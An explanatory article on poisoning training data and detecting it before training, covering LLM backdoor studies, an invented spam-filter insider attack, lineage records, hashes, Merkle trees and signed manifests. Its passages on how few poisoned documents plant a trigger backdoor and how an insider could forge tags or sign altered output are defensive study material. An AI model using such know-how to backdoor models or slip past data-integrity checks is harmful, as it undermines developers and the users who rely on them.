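# Data lineage and statistical checks for finding poisoned training data before training

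## How training data is poisoned and what can be checked before training

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing training data to make the resulting model misbehave. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. These examples may be captioned photographs, e-mails marked as spam, or a large part of the public web. Anyone who can change enough of them can therefore change the model without tampering with the code or computers that train it.

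Finding poisoned data before training is much cheaper than finding it afterward. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn from more text than any team could read. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if bad text gets into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text, developers may have to train the model again from scratch.

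### What attackers want and what they change

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. Others aim for a targeted error. For example, a poisoned spam filter might accept mail from one particular sender and handle everything else properly. A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their inputs.

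A planted belief needs no trigger. The attacker wants to reach the model's users by making it favour some claim, product or narrative whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They then tested which rival each model favoured in sentences it had not seen. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. With 0.001% poison, the figure was still 63.7%. Most of the effect faded after instruction tuning, a further round of training on clean example conversations. After tuning, the model trained with 0.1% poison preferred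 the attacker's choice 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for the clean model. This is encouraging, but the study tested only small models and one tuning recipe, so tuning can't be relied on to remove the effect.

Whatever the aim, an attacker can alter a dataset in four ways: adding records, changing the labels on existing ones, changing their content, or deleting some. Inspecting records one at a time won't reveal a deletion, because there is no bad record to find. If someone removes every example of one kind of fraud from a spam collection, the remaining messages are all unaltered and correctly labelled, but the filter won't learn to recognise that fraud. Finding the gap requires a count, an earlier copy of the dataset, or a comparison with other data.

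### From the source to the training run

Different people can tamper with training data at different stages. Somebody writes or records the data, and a developer downloads it or buys it from a supplier. It then sits in storage, perhaps for months. A curation pipeline extracts the useful text, removes duplicates and filters out what looks poor. The training program then reads the resulting training set in small batches.

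Outside contributors edit public pages or, as Graf and colleagues propose, post comments under other people's articles, and hope that a web crawler collects them. They have no access to the developer's systems and cannot know which pages will end up in the training data. Suppliers are better placed, since the developer has asked for their data. They matter most in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that teaches a model a task or a manner of answering. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of such infiltration is less well studied than that of attacks through the web.

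An intruder who breaks into storage or the connection used to transfer files can use all four methods, even after the filters have run. An insider can do the same with legitimate access, and may also be able to edit the pipeline or the records that others would use to detect the edit.

Which checks can catch the change depends on where it happens. One group of checks uses lineage, the recorded path of data from its source through storage and processing to a training run, to establish whether the data is what its source issued. Lineage is built from provenance records, which are metadata on who or what produced each piece of data, when, and by which operation. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file or a hash. If a supplier signs the hash of a batch and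 an intruder later edits one label in storage, the hash of the edited batch no longer matches the signed one.

Developers use statistical checks and exploratory analysis to see whether the content of the data looks wrong. They look for records or groups of records that do not fit with the rest, or they compare new data with trusted reference data, which they believe is clean.

Data can pass checks on its origin and still be poisoned. A hash is computed from the file's contents at the time, including any poison already there, so a later match doesn't show that the data was clean. A signature shows who approved the batch, but a dishonest or deceived supplier can approve a bad one. Data that looks normal may still have been tampered with, since a handful of altered labels may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between batches. Unusual content often has an innocent cause, such as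 a supplier taking on customers in another country or a change in file format.

### Five suppliers and 200 messages

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A company wants to train a spam filter, which is a type of classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes). It buys 100,000 messages, 20,000 from each of five suppliers, A to E. Each message has a label, spam or legitimate, and 20% of the messages in each supplier's unaltered data are spam. An attacker who works at supplier C takes 200 spam messages that contain a certain phrase, called the trigger, and relabels them as legitimate. If the attack succeeds, the trained filter will let through any spam that contains the trigger.

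| Supplier | Messages | Labelled spam, honest data | Labelled spam, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D and E, each | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 4,000 (20%) |
| C | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 3,800 (19%) |
| All five | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 19,800 (19.8%) |

The attacker makes the change before C computes its hashes and signs the batch, so the company receives exactly what C sent and every hash matches. If an intruder had made the same 200 changes in the company's own storage, comparing the hashes would have revealed the mismatch without anyone reading the messages.

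The poisoned records are 0.2% of the whole purchase, 1% of C's delivery and 5% of the messages from C that should be labeled spam. The percentage depends on which group of messages it is calculated over, which is one reason to record where each message came from.

To judge whether C's 19% is suspicious, the company needs to know roughly how much such a figure varies by chance. A distribution describes how often each possible value occurs, and a two-sample test checks whether two sets of data, such as C's messages and everyone else's, could have come from the same distribution. The test usually produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets did come from the same distribution. A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The p-value is not the probability that the batch is clean, and it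 cannot show whether an attacker or a change of customers caused the difference.

A false positive is a clean record or batch that a check flags by mistake, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean records or batches that it flags. If a company flags every batch for which a valid test gives a p-value below 0.01, it will flag about one clean batch in a hundred. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and it can be low even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a check flags all 200 poisoned messages and 1% of the 99,800 clean ones. It then produces 998 false positives, so its precision is 200 out of 1,198, or about one in six.

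Most tests work on numbers, so messages can be converted into embeddings before testing. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an image, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. Two offers of cheap loans would have similar embeddings even if they shared few words. An adaptive attacker, who knows which checks are in use and shapes the poison to pass them, can defeat any of these tools more easily.

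### How little poison is enough

An October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gave good reason to doubt that bigger models are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption bigger models would be safer, since 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

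The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

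The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. It made little difference that the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A second set of experiments, with a model that switched from English to German after the trigger, showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

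If the number of poisoned documents an attack requires, k, stays fixed as the number of documents in the corpus, N, grows, the poisoned share k/N shrinks towards zero. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model. If poisoned and clean documents are equally long, a random sample of 10,000 documents from the larger corpus has about a 1.6% chance of containing any poisoned documents. Under the same assumption, a filter that caught all 250 with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, would also flag about 155,000 clean documents.

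It is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own account of the work. The study tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and a narrow set of behaviours. It did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

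Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends a good deal on what the attacker wants. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor for models that act as agents, using a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last training stage, even with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times that of the 50,000-document run, it worked on 20%. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

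*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but with a much higher threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), equal-sized sets of poisoned examples from the same pool had success rates from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests with randomly chosen poisoned examples may therefore badly underestimate the danger.

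Theory has begun to catch up, though it does not yet explain the near-constant count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked in September 2026 how far poison damages a model's ordinary performance, as opposed to whether a backdoor works. They trained pairs of models, one clean and one with a share ε of poisoned tokens, and compared their perplexity P on clean text:

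Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

The damage Δ followed a power law in the poisoned share ε, and the exponent a was not a whole number. This is odd because a should be 2 in a smooth problem. A little poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and near the best solution the error grows with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal and training limits how much any extreme example counts. A looser limit preserves more of that signal but also gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise changes with ε.

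In their solvable model, the exponent is q/(q+2) when data is scarce relative to what there is to learn and 2 − 2/q when it is ample, where q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold when data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is ample. The researchers describe the link between this model and the training of real language models as a hypothesis, and they used larger shares of poison than a backdoor needs. Still, if the law holds roughly, a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge corpus would barely affect general performance.

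Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a case closer to the spam example. An attacker, possibly an insider, adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class in a simple classifier's training data and relabels those records as the other class. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². In the spam example, π is 200 out of 20,000, or 1%, so the change is on the order of one in ten thousand, and the company could test its finished filter on ordinary mail without noticing it.

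Seddik and Seddik also calculate how much stronger the trigger must be as the poisoned share of the data, π, falls. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) in a model that only weighs fixed features, and as π^(−1/4) in one that learns its own features, as modern networks do. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Seddik and Seddik call this mechanism "consistent with" the finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough, but it is at best part of the explanation. Their formula still requires a stronger trigger as the share falls, whereas the language models of 2025 learned the same trigger from the same 250 documents at every model size.

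## Recording where data came from and how it was changed

Suppose a customer complains about a message that the spam filter let through. An engineer searches the training data and finds a very similar message labelled legitimate. The company needs to know how that label got there and what other data came in the same way. It can find out from lineage records if someone was keeping them before the problem began.

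### Entities, activities and agents

Lineage forms a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013) provides a general vocabulary for such graphs. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a dataset. An activity, such as a deduplication run, takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The arrows stand for relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of", and they point from a result back to whatever came before it. A revised file counts as a new entity, so the old version stays in the graph.

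*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) extends the provenance graph to the training software and the finished models, because tampered code can spoil a model even if its data is clean.

Supplier C might have put together its delivery in the steps below, starting with two mail archives, P with 12,000 messages and Q with 9,000.

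| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Archives P and Q | 21,000 messages | Merge script |
| Deduplication | The merged messages | 20,000 distinct messages | Deduplication script |
| Labelling | The distinct messages | Four files of 5,000 labelled messages | Four labellers, one per file |
| Release | The four files | Version 1 of C's dataset | C's data manager |
| Training run | Version 1 and the deliveries from A, B, D and E | The spam filter | The company |

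Recording that a process used one thing and generated another does not prove that the second came from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the merge used both archives, but a particular message may have come from P alone, and nobody could tell from the table. Whoever records the graph has to state derivations separately.

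### Why a record is there and where its contents came from

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a piece of data in a database. Its why-provenance is the source data that influenced its being there. Its where-provenance is the place or places it was copied from.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel site. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and number of every agency that offers boat trips. BayTours has two, to Santa Cruz and to Monterey, and either one is enough to put it in the results. Its why-provenance therefore consists of two sets, each containing the agency's entry and one of the two tours. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the table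 of agencies.

Both ideas help in a poisoning investigation. The text of the bad spam message came from a mail archive, but its label came from one of C's labellers, so the two parts of the record have different where-provenance. Why-provenance matters for deduplication. If archives P and Q both contained the same message, either copy would have been enough to put it in the dataset. If the log listed only the copy the script kept, say P's, and the text were poisoned, the company might wrongly clear Q.

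Cheney and colleagues also show that two queries that always return the same results can have different where-provenance. In their example, one query copies the agency's name from the first table and the other copies it from the second. A lineage record should therefore include the version of the code that ran.

### Tracing a bad record back and then forward

In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the chart's provenance record back to the figures behind it and then to a government dataset, and learns who compiled the chart and for which firm.

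The spam company's engineer can trace the mislabelled message in the same way, back to version 1 of C's dataset, then to one of the four labelled files, and then to the account of one member of staff, labeller 3. The engineer can trace the text further back, through deduplication and the merge, to archive P. The archive contained no labels, so the wrong label must have entered at the labelling step or later. This does not prove that labeller 3 is the attacker, since someone else may have used the account or edited the file afterwards.

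The engineer then follows the graph forward from labeller 3 to every file with that person's labels, every dataset version built from those files and every model trained on those versions. If C had reused the labels in a smaller dataset for another customer, the trace would find that dataset too, even though nobody had complained about it. If the fault had been in the text, the engineer would instead trace forward from archive P to everything built from it.

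In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced public datasets this way for post-training, the training stages after pretraining. They began with 83 widely used datasets. Language-model agents read each dataset's documentation, papers and blog posts, listed the datasets it drew on with supporting evidence, and then did the same for those datasets. The agents discarded any link whose supposed source was newer than the dataset derived from it, and people reviewed the links in which the agents had low confidence. The finished graph had 430 datasets and 971 links.

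The researchers used this graph to trace benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in training data. Contamination is usually accidental, but it spreads in the same way as poison. Two datasets contained questions from Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, with leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%. A third, Caco-1.3M, did not include the test directly but inherited 37.95% of its questions from the other two.

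The same data can also enter a dataset by more than one route. This made 46.48% of the records redundant in open-instruct-v1, another of the datasets. If the repeated data were poisoned, the extra copies might help an attacker reach the number of examples needed for a backdoor.

### Tracking datasets, files or records

A trace narrows the search further when the company tracks smaller units of data. Suppose each of the five suppliers delivers four files, one per labeller, with 5,000 messages each. Suppose also that labeller 3's account changed 260 labels after first setting them, 200 for the attack and 60 as honest corrections.

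| Unit tracked | Entries to keep | Messages under suspicion after one bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | 20,000 from supplier C |
| File | 20 | 5,000 from labeller 3 |
| Record, with label history | 100,000 | 260 that the account changed |

Tracking by dataset is enough to tell whether a model used anything from supplier C. Tracking by file narrows the search to one person's work, as long as the files stay separate. To find the changed labels, the company needs an entry for each record that shows who set its label, when, and what the label was before.

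At 100 bytes per message, entries for the whole purchase would take up only 10 megabytes. The largest training set in the 2025 backdoor study by Souly and colleagues had roughly 155 million documents, so entries of the same size would take up about 15.5 gigabytes, compared with very roughly a terabyte of text. If each of five processing steps wrote its own entry for every document, the total would be about 78 gigabytes, or more if the entries included full web addresses. For text, storage is therefore probably less of an obstacle than changing every program in the pipeline to pass the entries on.

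Tracking data by file stops working once the files are merged and shuffled. Developers commonly do this before training so that each batch contains a mix of all the data. If the company shuffles all 100,000 messages into 20 new files, each will contain about ten poisoned messages, and tracing any new file back will lead to all 20 originals. Each record therefore needs an identifier that stays with it, which can't be a line number because shuffling changes those.

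After a language model rewrites a message, hashes and searches for shared phrases cannot reliably connect the new version to the original. Li and colleagues point out that links taken from documentation still hold, because they do not depend on similar wording. To keep the link for a single record, the pipeline has to store the original's identifier, the model and its version, and the prompt. A model may also combine several records into one, so a record can have several parents.

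Fully synthetic text may have no parent record at all. Its nearest ancestor is the model that wrote it, and behind that model lies everything in its own training data. In practice a backward trace stops at the model, if anyone noted which model it was. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that the most common generator of synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. The problem is not a marginal one, since according to *OpenDataArena* (2025) most new open post-training datasets come from rewriting, combining or distilling existing ones. (To distil is to train on a stronger model's answers.)

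### Capturing and exchanging the records

A company can record lineage while its pipeline runs or reconstruct it later, which Cheney and colleagues call the eager and lazy approaches. Eager recording slows processing and takes up space, but the records remain useful after the source is gone. Lazy tracing adds no work until somebody needs the lineage, but it then requires the source, the output and the exact transformation. It fails if a supplier has deleted its archive or a web page has changed, so eager recording is safer for data from outside the company.

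OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage as a pipeline runs. When a job starts or finishes, the software automatically sends an event that identifies the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote. These events usually describe whole tables or files, so the company still needs identifiers on individual records. They also miss changes made outside the pipeline, such as someone editing a file's labels by hand.

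Dataset versioning can help reveal such edits. A versioning tool saves each state of the data under a fixed identifier, commonly a hash of its contents. The log of a training run can include the identifier of the version used. If C had saved a version before the attack, comparing it with the delivered version would show the 260 changed labels.

Other formats describe a dataset to people who did not make it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a set of questions for a dataset's creators. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists its topics as motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. An engineer can learn from the answers what the data should look like, for instance that a supplier collected mail in only one country. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, is meant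 for programs to read and covers a dataset's files, their checksums and the fields in each record.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, note that two formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to include details specific to AI. A company with a bill for each of its models can quickly look up which ones used a suspect dataset, but not which records are bad. Some tools write and sign the bill during training. This is better than compiling it afterwards from a model's public description, because the quality of that information depends on what the publisher chose to write.

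Only some of the fields in these formats help to find tampering. These include the source and its version, the time of collection, the operation and its code version, the responsible account, the parent record and the hash. Record counts before and after each step are easy to keep and can reveal a deletion. If deduplication takes in 21,000 messages and removes 1,000 duplicates, 20,000 should remain, so a file of 19,700 leaves 300 unaccounted for. The licence, permitted uses, attribution wording and citation serve legal purposes and don't show whether anyone altered a label. The creator's name helps with both legal questions and finding tampering.

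### How complete the records are in practice

Much of the evidence comes from studies of licences, which required tracing datasets to their sources. Mahari and other legal and machine-learning researchers audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data, were unspecified. Of the licences that Hugging Face did give and the group analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the original author's licence, often a more permissive one. The group blames repeated repackaging and relicensing, the effort of crediting sources, and the fear of copyright claims.

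The follow-up audit by Longpre and colleagues covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. The researchers traced each one by hand to its original sources, sometimes through several code repositories, websites and papers. Less than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use. Conditions set at the source were often missing from the description by the time the data reached its users. There is little reason to expect collection dates or labellers' names to survive copying any better.

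*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets in their metadata, while 29.6% named the model they were built on. In the same study, 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally explains what a dataset is.

Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to build a CycloneDX bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The dataset field was filled in for 38,542 of them, or 39%. Heavily used models are probably better documented, which would explain much of the gap between 39% and 7.1%, but neither figure measures whether the dataset lists are complete or accurate.

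The bills averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, which overstates their value for tracing. All of them got full marks for the format's required fields, which mainly identify the model, but they averaged 19.5% for the model-card fields, which include datasets and limitations. The tool also found a description in almost every case, but only 211 had real content instead of placeholder text.

### How missing and false metadata misleads an investigation

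So many source fields are blank that an empty one gives little reason to suspect tampering. The harm comes later, when a forward trace stops at the missing link and the models beyond it look clean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot to report or chose to hide. The licence study *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) has the same limitation, because it relies on what publishers report about themselves and covers only the popular, disclosed part of the supply chain.

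Vague entries also make data harder to trace. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that models' metadata often gave incomplete dataset names, for instance without the organisation, and that the full names had to be searched for. If two organisations use the same short name, an investigator who guesses wrong will examine the wrong data.

Dates can also mislead. Mahari and colleagues used a work's publication date as the latest possible date for its text, which is reasonable for a licence audit. But if someone vandalised a web page for one week in March, a dataset published in June may contain a copy of the page made before, during or after that week.

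Deliberately false entries can do more damage. Suppose the attacker at C gains access to the company's source tags and swaps those on the 200 poisoned messages with those on clean messages from A, B, D and E, 50 from each. Every supplier still appears to have delivered 20,000 messages. An engineer traces one bad message to D and discards everything tagged D. The company loses 19,950 clean messages, removes only 50 of the 200 poisoned ones, and keeps buying from C.

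In W3C's model, a bundle is a set of provenance records that has its own provenance. An engineer can use it to check who wrote a tag and when, and so tell apart the tags that the company's software attached on delivery and those that somebody changed later. Impossible dates, such as a source newer than the dataset built from it, also expose some false links. A careful forger will avoid such dates and may alter the bundle too, so the company also has to protect the lineage records with hashes, signatures and storage that no single employee can rewrite.

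## Detecting changes between collection, storage and training

A lineage record may correctly show that supplier C delivered 20,000 messages in March, but somebody could have edited the file or the record since then. Hashes let the company test for both kinds of edit.

### How a hash exposes a changed file

Supplier C runs its file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. C sends the result to the company, which runs the same function on the file it received and compares the two results. If they match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. Changing a single label would change about half of the 256 bits. The company can repeat the comparison when it takes the file out of storage and again just before training.

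Hashing can detect a change however small or well hidden it is. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an attack in which an intruder copies an image dataset, alters it and puts it back. No pixel value moves by more than 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, and every class keeps the same number of images. People would struggle to see the difference and counting the images wouldn't reveal it, but every altered file has a new hash. Zahálka recommends hashing the data and keeping redundant copies so that the owner can restore the originals.

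Harmless edits, such as different line endings or reordered rows, also change a text file's hash, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

The hash function must make it impractical to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256. Cryptographers published collisions for MD5, an older function, in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce them. A dishonest supplier could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file with the same MD5 hash, let the company inspect the clean one, and later deliver the poisoned one. MD5 would probably still expose an intruder who edits an honest supplier's data, because it is very hard to match the hash of a file that someone else wrote.

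Stokes and colleagues observed in 2021 that training datasets rarely came with anything better than an MD5 hash on a website. Even a strong hash posted there gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash.

### One hash for millions of records

A single hash of a whole file shows that something changed but not where. Hashing every record separately shows where, but then the company has to protect a long list of hashes, and a deletion can go unnoticed if somebody removes a record along with its hash. A Merkle tree solves both problems. It starts with one hash per record, hashes these together in pairs, and repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one, called the root, is left.

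The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy function in place of SHA-256. In this example, each record has a hash between 0 and 100, and the hash of a pair is the remainder after dividing 3 × left + 5 × right by 101. This function would be useless for security because anyone could find collisions by hand. Four messages have the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 63. An intruder changes the label of message 3 from spam to legitimate, and its hash changes from 8 to 71.

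| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Messages 1 and 2 | Messages 3 and 4 | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 17 | 42 | 8 | 63 | 59 | 36 | 54 |
| Altered version | 17 | 42 | 71 | 63 | 59 | 23 | 90 |

The company compares the roots first. The root is now 90 instead of 54, so the data has changed. One level down, the left pair's hash is still 59 but the right pair's is 23 instead of 36, so the change is in message 3 or 4. Comparing the hashes of those two messages with their original values identifies message 3. With real data, this search takes about as many steps as the tree has levels, which is 17 for the 100,000 messages and 28 for the roughly 155 million documents in the largest backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues.

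The tree also lets someone prove that one record belongs to an approved dataset without handing over the rest. C can show that message 3 was in the approved version by sending only the message and the numbers 63 and 59. The company hashes the message to 8, combines 8 with 63 to get 36, and combines 59 with 36 to get 54, which matches the approved root. For 155 million documents and SHA-256, the proof is 28 hashes of 32 bytes, or 896 bytes. Storing the whole tree would take about 10 gigabytes, but the company only has to keep the 32-byte root safe.

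Deleting or reordering records also changes the root. The tree can therefore be used to detect deletions, which inspecting records one at a time always misses. A company that wants the same records to produce the same root regardless of their order can sort them by identifier before building the tree.

### Signatures and append-only logs

The root is only useful if the company knows that it came from C. C therefore signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who alters the data can compute a new root but can't sign it as C. To confirm that the public key belongs to C, the company usually relies on a certificate, a statement signed by an authority that both sides trust.

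A valid signature doesn't show that a dataset is current, because old signatures remain valid. An intruder could replace version 2 of a dataset with version 1, which the same party also signed, and undo a correction. The date on a signature comes from the signer's own clock, as Stokes and colleagues point out, and an attacker may have set that clock.

An append-only log preserves the order of events. In the simplest design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody rewrites the entry for C's March delivery, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide this, the forger has to rewrite every later entry, and the last hash will still differ from the one that other people noted down earlier. The protection therefore depends on outsiders keeping copies, because an operator who holds the only copy can rebuild the whole log without anyone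 noticing.

Such a log would have helped against the forger in the previous section, who swapped the source tags on 200 messages so that they pointed away from C. If the company had logged the root of the tagged data on delivery, the data with swapped tags would have produced a different root.

### Authenticating data, software and models together

VAMP, a Microsoft design by Stokes and colleagues, joins these parts into one system. It is built around manifests, which are signed files that each describe a dataset, a piece of software or a model. A manifest contains an identifier, the location of the master copy, the encoding, a copyright string, one or more SHA-2 hashes of the contents, and references to the manifests of whatever the described item was made from. For a dataset, the hashes cover the labels as well as the data.

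Whoever creates a dataset signs its manifest, and the creators of the training software do the same for their code, packages and containers. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature on each manifest and recomputes the hashes of the training data, the validation data and the software. Training begins only if everything matches. The developer then signs a manifest for the finished model, which can refer to the datasets used to train it, and users check that manifest before they run the model. If someone edited a label, the training code or the model's parameters after the relevant manifest was signed, one of these checks fails.

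The developer can check a dataset once at the start or piece by piece during training. Checking piece by piece also detects changes an intruder makes to the file after the first check. Stokes and colleagues suggest a hash for each minibatch, the small group of records that a model processes in one training step. The best minibatch size is often unknown in advance, so the dataset's creator would have to compute a set of hashes for every size a developer might choose. A Merkle tree with one hash per record avoids this, because the training program can check any group of records against the same root.

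The manifests, or their hashes, also go into an append-only ledger. Stokes and colleagues report no overhead measurements of their own and refer instead to the system they extended, which authenticates news photos and videos. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes that system's ledger, which keeps entries in a Merkle tree and periodically signs the root. A publisher gets a receipt that anyone can verify later without contacting the ledger. In tests with one to seven computers, the ledger accepted about 30,000 to 57,000 entries a second, with an average delay of 80 to 248 milliseconds.

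Those tests measured how fast the ledger records short strings, not how long it takes to hash a dataset. The ledger is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since one entry per dataset version is enough. Even a separate entry for each of 155 million documents would take less than an hour and a half at 30,000 a second. Hashing requires reading all the data, which takes about 33 minutes per terabyte at 500 megabytes a second, and several machines can share the work.

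### Cropping, tokenising and deduplicating

Developers deliberately change data between collection and training. They crop images, remove duplicates and convert text to tokens, and each step produces files whose hashes differ from those of the originals. The original hash can't be used to verify the result, so each output needs its own hash and a signed entry that links it to the hash of the input, the hash of the code and the settings used. VAMP does this with "transformation manifests", which point to one or more source manifests.

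A signed link is still a claim that may be false. England and colleagues warn that an object may be unrelated to the original that its manifest refers to, and that users must decide whether to trust the signer. If an attacker at C runs the real deduplication script, edits 200 labels in its output, and then hashes and signs the edited file as the script's output, all the hashes will match.

To expose this, a checker has to run the logged code on the logged input and compare the outputs. The step must give the same result every time, so the developer has to fix random seeds and software versions and write the records in a set order. When each output depends on only one input, as with cropping or tokenising, the checker can repeat the step for just a random sample. If 200 of 100,000 records are false, a sample of 1,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. Deduplication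 is harder to sample because whether a record is a duplicate depends on all the others, so the checker generally has to repeat the whole step.

The company can't rerun hand labelling in this way, so it has to rely on the labeller's signature and on having other people label some of the same messages.

For photos and videos, England and colleagues add a faint watermark that survives light editing, such as recompression, but not the replacement of part of the picture. Software can use the watermark to find the original's manifest even though the hash no longer matches. The publisher has to insert the watermark before release, so this won't help with images already in a dataset.

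### What signing standards cover

Current tools are more developed for models than for datasets. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provides a library and a command-line tool for signing models of any format and size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool writes a manifest with the path and hash of every file in the model's folder. The manifest can also hold other details, including information about datasets. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

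Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool. OpenSSF (2025) followed with a specification that Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others contributed to. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, was still labelled "alpha", which normally means that software is at an early stage.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, when a developer selects it for an application, and when it is used as input to another model. These checks can detect tampering with a finished model, but they don't authenticate the data that went into it. If a manifest merely names a dataset, the signature shows only that the signer named it.

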